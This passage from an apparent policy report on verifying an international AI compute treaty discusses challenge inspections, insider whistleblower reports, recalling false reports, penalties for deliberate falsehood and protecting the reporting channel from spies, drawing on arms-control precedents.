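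Once inside, inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It can also require inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is not part of a violation.

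Some of these measures would work well in a data centre. Inspectors could choose 200 servers at random, and agreed software could report only whether each one was running a permitted job. But a right to log off the computers would defeat the purpose of the inspection, because inspectors need to examine the computers.

### Why nobody has used them

By May 2002, five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Scher reported in June 2026 that none had yet done so. After the Douma attack in 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

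Tucker suggests that states hesitate for political reasons, to protect their intelligence sources, and because the accused state might demand an inspection in return. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Russia backed Syria but would have needed 30 other votes to block an inspection, so if its protection mattered, it must have been political.

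No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the first request would probably look like an extraordinary accusation, which gives every state another reason not to make it. Tucker also reports a worry that the right to request inspections would lose its power to deter if it went unused.

### The test-ban treaty's vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes inspections harder to get than the chemical weapons treaty does, under which an inspection happens unless enough members object. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test-ban treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request.

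The treaty text, in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), also requires an inspection request to rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information that states collect lawfully with their own equipment, or both. An insider's word alone would not be enough. According to FAS's *Article IV*, some negotiators did not want to accept states' own technical information because they thought the countries with the best equipment would use it selectively.

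The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself while the council considers the request, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. These procedures have never been used, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including North Korea, have ratified it.

Requiring technical evidence would make planting a false report much harder, but it would also block true reports about well-hidden projects. A reasonable compromise would be to let an insider's report alone justify every step up to limited access, and to require some independent evidence for a full inspection.

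An AI treaty should not copy the test-ban treaty's rule that no state has to accept two inspections at once. A test-ban inspection can last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more. If an AI treaty had the same rule and time limits, a state could plant a report against one of its own clean sites and keep inspectors away from its other sites for up to 130 days.

### What the draft AI agreement would require

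Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but changed who decides whether to inspect. An inspection needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which Article X does not define. It also needs the consensus of an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China as members. The article does not require an accused member to recuse itself, so on a plain reading, either country could block any inspection on its own territory.

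A consensus rule could block an inspection even if both governments were honest. In the earlier example, the same evidence raised the accuser's estimate of the probability of a violation from 50% to 95% and the accused state's from 1% to 18%. With a threshold of 20%, the accuser would vote to inspect and the accused would vote against.

*Article X*, a version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, requires only a majority of the council. That would help if the council were large, but a majority of a two-member council still requires both members. The article also doesn't define "credible information".

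| Rule | Who can start it | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | "All appropriate information" | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Access within 108 hours of landing |
| Test-ban inspection | Any member state | Technical data | At least 30 council members must agree | Arrival within six days of the request |
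| IAEA special inspection in North Korea | The agency | The state's information is "not adequate" | The state agrees, or the Board demands access | "Without delay" |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Any party, or the council | "Credible information" | Council consensus | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |

Once the council has agreed to an inspection, the draft is stricter than the chemical weapons treaty. The state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search people as well as vehicles leaving it. But Article X gives the council no deadline for its decision, so a member could stall without ever voting no.

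Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, which could cause more delay unless they have agreed on a list beforehand. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That would protect states from harassment, but a state could use up the limit by planting reports against its own clean sites. Inspections that the state provoked should therefore not count toward the limit.

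Defining "credible information" as a probability above an agreed threshold, with a statement of how many separate origins the evidence has, would help. Someone other than the accused would also have to apply the definition. The chemical weapons treaty's voting rule would achieve this if the council had enough members. With a council of two, an international judge whom the host country has agreed to in advance, as Scher suggests, may be a better choice. A judge could decide within hours and see the engineer's evidence in private, though the draft would first need to drop its rule that the United States and China receive everything.

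### Routine and random visits

An inspection is less of an accusation if inspectors visit everyone. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors at a plant in the other's country without alleging a violation. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

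Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of AI computing, with routine visits to the most important sites. Unusual readings would also trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. But if the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of 480 sites each month, it would send inspectors on almost five needless visits.

Random visits could also hide the reason for an inspection. Suppose a verifier makes ten visits a month to those 480 sites, choosing nine at random and one because of a report, or all ten at random when it has no report to follow up. A company that receives a visit would then see no more than a one-in-ten chance that somebody had reported it, unless it had other reasons for suspicion. The inspectors should follow the same routine at every site, because going straight to the two halls would reveal that they were acting on a report.

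Planting a report would become less rewarding too. In the earlier model, a successful planted report was worth 10 to the planter. Suppose 6 of that came from publicity and 4 from the inspection. If nobody could tell which visits followed a report, the publicity would be worth nothing. The site would have had about a 25% chance of a visit that year anyway, so the inspection would be worth only 3. With a 30% chance of success, the planter's expected gain would be 0.9, against an expected loss of 2 from being caught. The planter could still get publicity by leaking the accusation to a newspaper, so the verifier should never confirm or deny that a report led to a visit.

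Routine visits would also help honest reports. If they removed enough stigma to halve *C*, the threshold would fall from 20% to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 11%, and the verifier could act on weaker evidence without treating anyone unfairly.

But random visits would not replace insiders. With ten visits a month across 480 sites, a site would have only about a 2% chance of being visited during a month-long training run. Random visits would also miss the electrician's warehouse, because the state never declared it. The verifier could also list other buildings that use a lot of electricity, but owners of factories and bitcoin mines would reasonably ask why an AI treaty applied to them.

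### When the violator finishes first

Critics of high thresholds argue that the model may already exist by the time the verifier is confident. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process, and penalties that increase in stages.

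The deadlines in the draft agreement support this criticism. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The 20,000 chips in the electrician's warehouse could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours, before the state had to acknowledge the concern.

In the earlier calculation, inspecting the 35 detailed reports immediately gave a net gain of 5, and waiting for the power check raised it to 20. But if every real run finished during the wait, catching one might be worth only 1 instead of 4, because the company could already have copied the model. Waiting would then give a net gain of 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2, so the verifier would do better to inspect at once.

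This is a good argument for speed, but a weaker one for a very low threshold. The verifier could check records, study satellite images and prepare a team at the same time. A standing rule that every developer must keep its logs for a year would also help, because the verifier could still expose a finished run, and a company that had deleted its logs would already be in breach.

When a run really is about to finish, the treaty could allow a limited visit within hours and require a lower probability of a violation than it does for a full inspection. Fabricators and rivals would soon learn to claim that every run is about to finish, so the verifier should ask how the insider knows the end date and work out whether the number of chips described could finish the run by then.

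## Correcting the record and penalising deliberate falsehood

Suppose inspectors search the two halls and find only ordinary customer work, and the engineer then admits that she invented the training run. By then, a dozen governments may have read briefings that repeat her claims. The verifier has to withdraw those claims, decide what should happen to her, and clear the company.

### Withdrawing a report

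Before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies had no common rule for recalling a bad report, which is one reason a known fabricator's claim about mobile laboratories stayed in use. They adopted one in August 2005. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020), from the office that oversees the agencies, replaced it with the following procedure:

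1. The agency sends a notice to everyone who received the original report. If it is withdrawing several reports, it sends a separate notice for each.
2. The subject line begins "substantive recall" if the agency doubts the information, the source or the analysis. Agencies may no longer use older terms such as "burn notice" there.
3. The notice identifies the original report, explains what was wrong with it and what recipients should do, and names someone who can answer questions.
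4. Every agency looks for its own papers that repeat or rely on the recalled report, and promptly tells their readers.
5. A central database lets users check whether a report has been recalled.

Finding affected papers would have been very difficult in 2005, when the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq reported that nobody could tell which papers relied on which information. The Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, now requires numbered notes that identify each source unambiguously. Agencies must also keep a copy of each paper with all its notes. Urgent papers can go out without notes for up to 30 days, so a recall in that period could miss some of them.

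The recall policy does not explicitly require a new judgement without the withdrawn report. An AI verifier should make one, and doing so involves more than deleting a paragraph. In the earlier example of 100 reports, an allegation with convincing detail and matching drops in power use had a 70% chance of being true. Once the verifier withdraws the engineer's report, only the power readings remain. The starting figure of 10% has to go too, because that was the share of reports that were true, not the share of sites that break the rules. Suppose 1% of sites are in violation, and the drops appear at 70% of those sites and 5% of innocent ones. The probability of a violation is then

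0.01 × 0.7 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 12%

### How officials can misuse a recall

There is little public evidence on how well agencies follow these rules, but two disputed cases suggest that officials can use a recall to suppress a report they dislike.

On September 25, 2020, the FBI's office in Albany circulated a source's claim that China was making fake American driving licences to produce postal votes for Joe Biden. Headquarters ordered a recall the same day. In the recall notice, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the FBI said it wanted to interview the source again and told recipients to "destroy all copies". The source then gave more detail supporting the claim, but headquarters never reissued the report.

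In a letter to Congress, FBI (2025) listed the reasons officials gave for recalling the report. They thought it lacked authority and might be foreign disinformation, but one email said the report would contradict the FBI director's testimony. He had testified only the day before, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Bombshell Records Showing FBI Headquarters Interfered with Alleged Chinese Election*, in which the committee's Republican chairman calls the recall political. The letter came from new FBI leaders who were critical of the old ones. The source had the information secondhand, so caution may have been justified, but protecting a director's testimony is a bad reason to withdraw a report.

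In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports after a presidential advisory board found them politically biased. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) argued that later events had proved one of them right, a report on women who recruit for white supremacist movements. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* that such decisions belong to intelligence professionals, not political appointees.

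An accused state with a seat on the AI treaty's council would have a reason to recall true reports. The verifier's own staff should therefore decide on recalls, and the recall notice should specify which fact or source failed. The verifier should also lock recalled reports away instead of destroying them, so a reviewer can check whether the recall was justified.

### Why people keep believing withdrawn claims

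In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a cupboard had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. A 2012 review led by Stephan Lewandowsky found that in experiments like this, a retraction at most halved the number of references to the false information.

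The effect may be smaller in other settings. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average, a correlation of about 0.05. But corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, people had heard it repeatedly, or the correction came late, and all three conditions applied to Curveball's story.

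Experts also overlook retractions. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction.

Corrections work better when they offer another explanation. In a 2010 experiment by Ullrich Ecker, Lewandowsky and David Tang, readers relied less on false information if they received an alternative account or a specific warning that people tend to keep relying on such information after it is corrected. Doing both reduced this reliance further but did not eliminate it. A recall notice should therefore explain the evidence as well as tell governments to ignore the engineer's report. If the heavy traffic between the chips came from a weather simulation, the notice should say so. Analysts who never read the report should make the new judgement, because those who did can't be sure they are disregarding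 it.

### Honest mistakes and lies

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) offers a model for deciding who deserves protection. Article 6 protects whistleblowers only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it. Article 23 requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and compensation for the damage they cause. The authorities must establish that the person knew the information was false, so they cannot penalise someone just because a report was unconfirmed.

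According to the directive's preamble, a whistleblower's motives should be irrelevant. A "good faith" test like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can leave whistleblowers unprotected because of their motives. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2004 against a whistleblower who had reasonably believed her allegations, because she had made them mainly out of personal antagonism. Parliament dropped good faith as a condition of protection in 2013, though bad faith can still reduce compensation by up to a quarter.

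The AI treaty could keep the phrase but define it as having reasonable grounds for belief. That definition would apply to different reports as follows.

| Kind of report | Does the insider keep her protection? | Could she face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| Mistaken, with reasonable grounds | Yes | No |
| Mistaken, without reasonable grounds | No | No |
| Exaggerated | Yes, for the part she reasonably believed | Yes, for what she knew was false |
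| Fabricated | No | Yes |
| Planted through an insider who was fooled | Yes, if she had reasonable grounds | No |
| Planted through an insider who knew | No | Yes |

The directive does not address exaggeration separately, so the treatment of it here is a suggestion. An engineer who had overstated a real violation would have a strong reason not to correct herself without some protection for the true part of her report.

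An engineer who loses protection because she was careless could go to prison in her own country even if the treaty imposes no penalty. The verifier should therefore judge "reasonable grounds" by what someone in her job could have known. An electrician may have reasonable grounds for mistaking a bitcoin mine for an AI cluster, but a cluster manager probably would not.

### How penalties silence honest people

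The preamble to the European Union's directive notes that fear of retaliation often discourages potential whistleblowers. In a 2017 European Commission consultation, 85% of respondents thought that workers rarely or very rarely reported threats to the public interest, and the reason they cited most was fear of legal and financial consequences. The respondents had chosen to take part and were giving opinions about other people's behaviour, but their answers suggest that new penalties could discourage honest insiders.

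If the verifier penalised everyone whose report failed its independent check, it would punish 87 people in the example of 100 reports. Of the failed reports, 3 would be true, 57 would be honest mistakes and 27 would be planted, so at least 60 of the people punished would have been honest.

Requiring proof that someone knowingly lied would prevent most of these errors, but some honest insiders would still be afraid to report. If the verifier wrongly found 2% of honest insiders to be lying, and the penalty was ten years in prison, an honest engineer who reported would face an expected sentence of about ten weeks. She might reasonably stay silent, particularly if she had little to gain from reporting.

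Smaller penalties, such as losing a reward or paying compensation, would frighten fewer people. The treaty should also let insiders withdraw a false report without punishment before anyone acts on it, because a liar who expects prison will keep lying. An independent tribunal should decide who lied. If the inspected state could decide, it could call any true report a deliberate lie and prosecute the insider who made it.

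The 1984 Convention against Torture forbids sending an insider back to a country where she would probably be tortured, whatever she has done, so a finding that she lied would not justify returning her.

### States that make or sponsor false reports

States need different rules, because a government that requests an inspection has diplomats and intelligence agencies to check its claims. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires each state to "refrain from unfounded inspection requests". After an inspection, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. If it did, the council must examine whether that state should pay any of the costs. The requesting and inspected states can both take part in the review, and every member learns the result.

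These provisions are weak. They do not define abuse or set a charge, and "examine whether" does not oblige the council to impose one. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested them. An AI treaty should at least specify whether the costs include the company's lost computing time. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, stopping 20,000 chips for eight days would cost about $7.7 million. That could hurt a small state but would hardly deter a great power that hoped to delay a rival's model.

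Raising the charge could make honest states even more reluctant to request inspections. A better penalty for a state that has abused its right to request them would be to require independent evidence for its next few requests. This would also work against a rich state, and the verifier could still act on evidence from anyone else.

A state can avoid these penalties by using an intermediary. To hold the state responsible, investigators would have to show that the report was false, that whoever supplied it knew this, and that the state directed the supplier. If they are 80% sure of each point, given the ones before it, they are only 51% sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Another state could also have planted clues to shift the blame.

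The case of the Iraqi National Congress shows how hard it is to penalise deliberate falsehood. After the war, the CIA concluded that the group had directed a defector who reported possible construction of a new nuclear facility in Iraq, but that it had not directed the defector known as Curveball. The United States had been funding the group, so tracing its money would have led investigators back to the US government.

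Funding may not establish legal responsibility. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because there was no proof that it controlled the operations in which the abuses took place.

The treaty could also penalise conduct that is easier to prove. It could require a government that passes on someone else's allegation to disclose any doubts about the source in its written statement. If the government hid a warning that its source was a fabricator, the verifier could penalise it without having to prove who invented the story.

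### Paying only for confirmed reports

Baker and colleagues suggest paying insiders only when the verifier can confirm their allegations independently. This would reduce the incentive to lie for money, but how much depends on what counts as confirmation. Suppose the reward is $1 million and the verifier pays for every report that passes the power check, which 70% of true reports and 10% of planted ones do. An honest insider could expect $700,000 on average, while a liar as skilled as a planter could expect $100,000. Paying only after inspectors find a violation would cut the liar's expected reward to almost nothing, but some honest insiders would go unpaid because inspectors missed the violations they reported.

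Evidence from the insider's friends should not count as confirmation, since they could agree to share the reward. If the reward grows with the size of the violation, an insider may wait for a small breach to become a large one, which could be disastrous with AI. A fixed reward with a bonus for early reporting would be safer. The treaty would also need money for rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's awards depend on the fines it collects, but a treaty violation might not produce any.

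Withholding payment would not deter a state that wants its rival inspected. The state benefits as soon as inspectors enter the building, before anyone has confirmed or refuted the allegation, and it can tell its agent not to claim the money. Refusing a reward would not mark someone as an agent either, since an honest engineer might refuse it to avoid looking greedy. Routine visits would deter such a state more, because they make any one inspection less valuable.

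### After a false alarm

An inspection that finds nothing does not always clear the company. Suppose an allegation has a 23% chance of being true and inspectors would find half of all real violations. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to 13%. If they would find 95% of violations and still find nothing, it falls to 1.5%. The verifier should therefore publish what inspectors looked for, how much access they had and what they could have missed, as well as what they found. It should also distinguish an allegation it has refuted from one it merely could not confirm.

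Publishing results only for accused sites would expose the reports behind the visits. With ten visits a month, the verifier could instead publish the results for all 30 sites every three months, in the same format. If an accusation is already public, the verifier can clear the company immediately by answering it directly, without saying whether it had also received a report of its own, because even "our source was mistaken" would reveal to the employer that there was a source.

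The company may demand to know who accused it. The EU directive gives accused people the presumption of innocence, a right to be heard and access to their file, but it also protects the whistleblower's identity. Authorities may disclose that identity only when the law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate, and they must normally warn the whistleblower first. In an AI case, an independent judge could read the whole file and confirm that the verifier had given the company a fair summary. The verifier should normally protect even a proven liar's name, because her relatives could suffer for her lie and other insiders would see that their own names might be disclosed.

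Governments that repeated the allegation in public should correct it in public, and the recall notice should include a request to do so. A common fund under the treaty could also compensate the company for its losses, so that the company would not need to identify the engineer and sue her. The fund could recover the money from a state that had abused its right to request an inspection. It should cover only losses the company can document, because otherwise a state could plant reports against its own clean sites and profit from the compensation.

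## Keeping the reporting channel from serving spies

Promising to protect the engineer's name is only useful if the verifier can keep secrets, and several parties will try to get them. An honest insider may hand over a company's training methods along with her evidence, and a member state's spies on the verifier's staff may copy both. A state may send a false insider to find out what the verifier knows and how it works. The inspected state may break into the channel to find out who is reporting on it.

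Collecting less information would reduce all of these dangers, but the verifier needs detail to tell a true report from a planted one.

### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching for Iraq's banned weapons in 1991. It had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments, mainly the United States and Britain. By the mid-1990s the inspectors believed that Iraqi security units were moving material to hide it from them, and in 1996 they began recording the units' radio traffic. They relied on American, British and Israeli intelligence to help decode it. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also have been useful to anyone trying to find him.

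In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. According to The Washington Post, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. They reportedly used it for nearly three years to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

American officials replied that they had helped UNSCOM at its request to uncover what Iraq was hiding, and denied working with it to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. But his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including where Saddam Hussein was.

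Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, partly as an excuse to obstruct them. The accusation seems to have been at least partly true, though the inspectors were also doing real disarmament work. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The bombing and the dispute over sanctions would probably have caused a break anyway, but the reports of spying made it much harder for other governments to argue that Iraq should let UNSCOM back in.

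The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than officials on loan from governments. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. An AI verifier should copy both rules, although governments that get nothing back may share less. A little information would still leak, because a government that supplies a tip can see where the inspectors go next.

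The verifier's measuring devices could contain hidden transmitters, which call for a separate safeguard. Baker and colleagues suggest letting a data centre's owner inspect a random sample of the devices, a practice borrowed from the IAEA. If 5 of 100 devices contained a transmitter and the owner took 20 apart, the owner would have a 68% chance of finding at least one.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China both receive everything, so neither would need a spy on the staff to read an insider's report. Dropping that rule would protect the insider more than any amount of staff vetting.

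### Iran and the IAEA's documents

In 2025 Iran and the IAEA each accused the other of mishandling confidential documents. At the end of May the agency reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the activity dated back several years and was incompatible with a spirit of cooperation. In a 19-page reply, Iran rejected the charge as defamatory.

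Days later, Iran announced that its spies had taken thousands of secret documents from Israel. Iran also accused the agency of passing Israel confidential information that led to the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. Grossi said the Israeli documents seemed to concern the Soreq research centre, which the agency inspects.

The agency's complaint has some outside support, though not from a neutral source. In 2022 Israel's prime minister published what he said were IAEA papers that Iran had stolen and used to prepare its answers to inspectors. Iran's accusation looks weaker, because Israel did not need a leak to identify two of the scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. The UN Security Council had named them in a public sanctions list in 2007. A leak could still have told Israel more about their work.

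If Iran did read the agency's files, it could have predicted the agency's questions and prepared its answers. A company that read the engineer's file could prepare its logs in the same way. But even a false accusation of leaking can hurt a verifier, because it gives the inspected state a reason to refuse cooperation. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

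### Attempts to get inside from The Hague

On April 13, 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. An antenna and other equipment for breaking into wifi networks were under a coat in the boot of their hired car. At the time, the OPCW was looking into the Douma attack and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The four had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them instead of prosecuting them.

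Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, called the trip routine, and Russian officials said the men had come to check the security of their embassy's computers. That does not explain why they had parked next to the OPCW with the antenna in the boot. The Dutch also said that laptop data linked one of the men to an operation in Malaysia against the investigation of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

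An AI verifier could prevent this kind of attack fairly cheaply by keeping insiders' files on computers with no wireless equipment or internet connection. A spy who applied for a job would be harder to stop. In 2022 the Dutch turned back a man with a Brazilian identity who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague. They said he was a Russian military intelligence officer, while Russia said he was a wanted drug trafficker.

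Vetting will miss some spies, so the verifier should also limit how many people see each file. If every employee has a 2% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one spy sees the engineer's file is about 10% when five people have access and 64% when fifty do. The verifier can also divide the work so that the officer who checks her identity doesn't see her training logs and the analyst who studies the logs doesn't know her name.

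Even so, the verifier should assume that someone is listening. Butler said in 2004 that at least four permanent members of the Security Council had bugged him, and that he had held sensitive conversations in a noisy cafeteria or on walks in the park.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Spies may also work for the companies under inspection. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against him. According to the complaint, on September 30 OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised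 to enter it or attend meetings there.

Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations, which is a different offence from espionage, and the evidence of a link to the Saudi government is disputed. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that they also alleged the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for the engineer's family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

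No court has found that Alfozan spied for anyone. The judge first held him as a flight risk but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports the defence's argument that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that nobody should presume their investigation was complete. They then asked the court to take him back into custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was due on December 3.

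*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But executives discussed research and product plans in that room, so a recorder there could have picked up a great deal even if he took no files.

Whoever planted the recorder did not need a treaty's reporting channel, so closing the channel would do little to stop determined spies. The main risk the channel adds is that people who would never steal from their employer might tell an official body more than it needs to know.

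A spy could use the treaty as a defence, since an employee caught with a hidden recorder might claim to be gathering evidence of a violation. The treaty should protect people who tell the verifier what they know, but not people who bug meetings or copy files in bulk. An engineer who suspects a violation could note the date, the hall and the name of the log, and the verifier could officially request that log along with a dozen others. The treaty might allow her to copy a single document if she had good reason to think the company would destroy it.

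The verifier's interview rooms also need protection. A visitor could leave a similar device behind to record everyone who comes later, so the verifier should keep visitors' electronics outside and search the rooms after each group.

### False insiders and exposed sources

In 1987 a Cuban intelligence officer, Florentino Aspillaga, defected and told the CIA that nearly all the Cubans it believed it had recruited were working for Cuba. Cuba had been able to choose what the CIA heard from them, and could also learn what the CIA wanted to know, what equipment it issued and how its officers met their sources.

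A false insider could learn similar things from an AI verifier. If an interviewer asks about a week in August when two halls shut down, the company may conclude that the verifier has electricity records. If the interviewer then says that the insider's account does not match those records, the next false insider will bring a better account. The verifier should therefore not tell insiders which parts of their reports it has confirmed. This is hard on honest insiders, who may think nobody is listening, but the verifier can at least confirm that it has received and read their reports.

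A verifier may also be able to detect a false insider by telling her something true and harmless, such as the week of a routine visit it had already planned. If the company starts moving computing jobs out of the data halls just before that week, she may have passed the information on. But the company could have learned the date some other way, so this is only a reason to look at her more closely.

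Honest insiders face much greater danger if the inspected state finds the channel itself. According to news reports, Iran and China identified dozens of CIA sources around 2010 to 2013 after discovering the websites the agency used to communicate with them, and China executed many of those it caught. In 2022 Citizen Lab started from one of these websites and used public records to trace 885 of them. Some had neighbouring internet addresses, so finding one could lead to others.

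A website that only whistleblowers use can give the engineer away as soon as she visits it. The secure building proposed by Baker and colleagues avoids this, because other employees go there too.

### Limits on what an insider may disclose

Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and suggest what the verifier should investigate. She could hand over models, data or code in digital form only through technology that keeps them confidential.

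Limiting insiders to spoken reports would protect some secrets far better than others. An insider who talks for an hour might say 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text. At that rate, she would need almost 300 years of nonstop talking to read out the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. But she could explain a valuable training trick in a minute, so the agreed limits have to cover conversation as well as files.

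The parties would therefore also agree on what the verifier may ask or tell an employee. The company could question its staff after every visit to learn whether interviewers had pressed them for trade secrets. That is a fair protection, but the company could also use those conversations to look for the person who reported it. Letting employees complain about interviewers to an independent judge would be safer.

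Agreed questions also make coaching easier. The verifier could reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of 200 questions and randomly drawing ten for each interview. The company would have to prepare its staff for all 200, and a false insider would learn little from the questions because they would be chosen at random. But each question would come up in only one interview in 20, so the verifier would have to interview many employees to get several answers to it.

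Baker and colleagues also describe a way for an employee to check the company's declarations without showing them to the verifier:

1. The company puts the declarations, such as training code and a list of how much computing each project uses, on a personal computer.
2. The verifier takes a hash of the files, to confirm that the company has declared the same thing elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
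4. She tells the verifier whether the declarations are accurate.

The verifier knows that the reader has seen the files, and the company knows that the verifier has not. The company's representative also has a harder time intimidating the reader because he or she cannot see the screen. The computer is the main vulnerability, since whichever side supplies it could install hidden software. The company could use this to record which page she spent longest on, and the verifier could use it to copy the code. To reduce this risk, the two sides could buy an ordinary computer together, choose it at random from a shop's stock, and destroy its storage afterwards.

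### One-bit reports

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider an even stricter limit. In their "theoretical ideal", each employee who enters a neutral building would provide a single bit of information, such as a yes or no answer to whether she knows of a violation. The system would combine many employees' answers before showing the result to both the verifier and the inspected state.

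A spy on the verifier's staff would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer, because it cannot describe a training method. If the answers are secret, an engineer also cannot prove to her employer that she said no, which makes it harder for the employer to reward her for silence.

Pooling would protect her less than it seems, though, because a company that is cheating knows which employees know about it. If 200 employees visit and one says yes, but only five of them know about the cheating, the company has five suspects rather than 200. Harack and colleagues add that the company's government might identify her through its intelligence services, or lead employees to believe that it would punish everyone who could have reported.

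The company could narrow the list further if it controlled who visited together. If a group that includes the engineer produces a yes, and the same group without her does not, the company could infer that the yes was hers. The verifier should choose the groups and avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by only one or two people.

Another way to protect an insider is to have a machine change some answers at random, so that any yes might have come from the machine. Pollsters use a similar method for embarrassing questions. It works poorly here because so few people know of the violation. If the machine changed 5% of noes to yeses, it would produce about ten false yeses among 200 people, and that number would often vary by three either way, so one or two real yeses would not be noticeable.

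### How many reports should trigger action

Suppose each of the five people who know about the violation reports it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.7^5, or 17%. If one report is enough to trigger action, the verifier detects the violation 83% of the time. The chance that exactly one person reports is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4, or 36%, so if the verifier requires two reports, detection falls to 47%.

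Requiring two reports makes false alarms much less common. In the table, each honest employee at a clean site has an assumed 0.1% chance of saying yes by mistake, perhaps because she misunderstood the question. The detection figures include only reports from the five who know.

| Situation among 200 employees | Chance of an alarm if one report is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A violation that five people know about | 83% | 47% |
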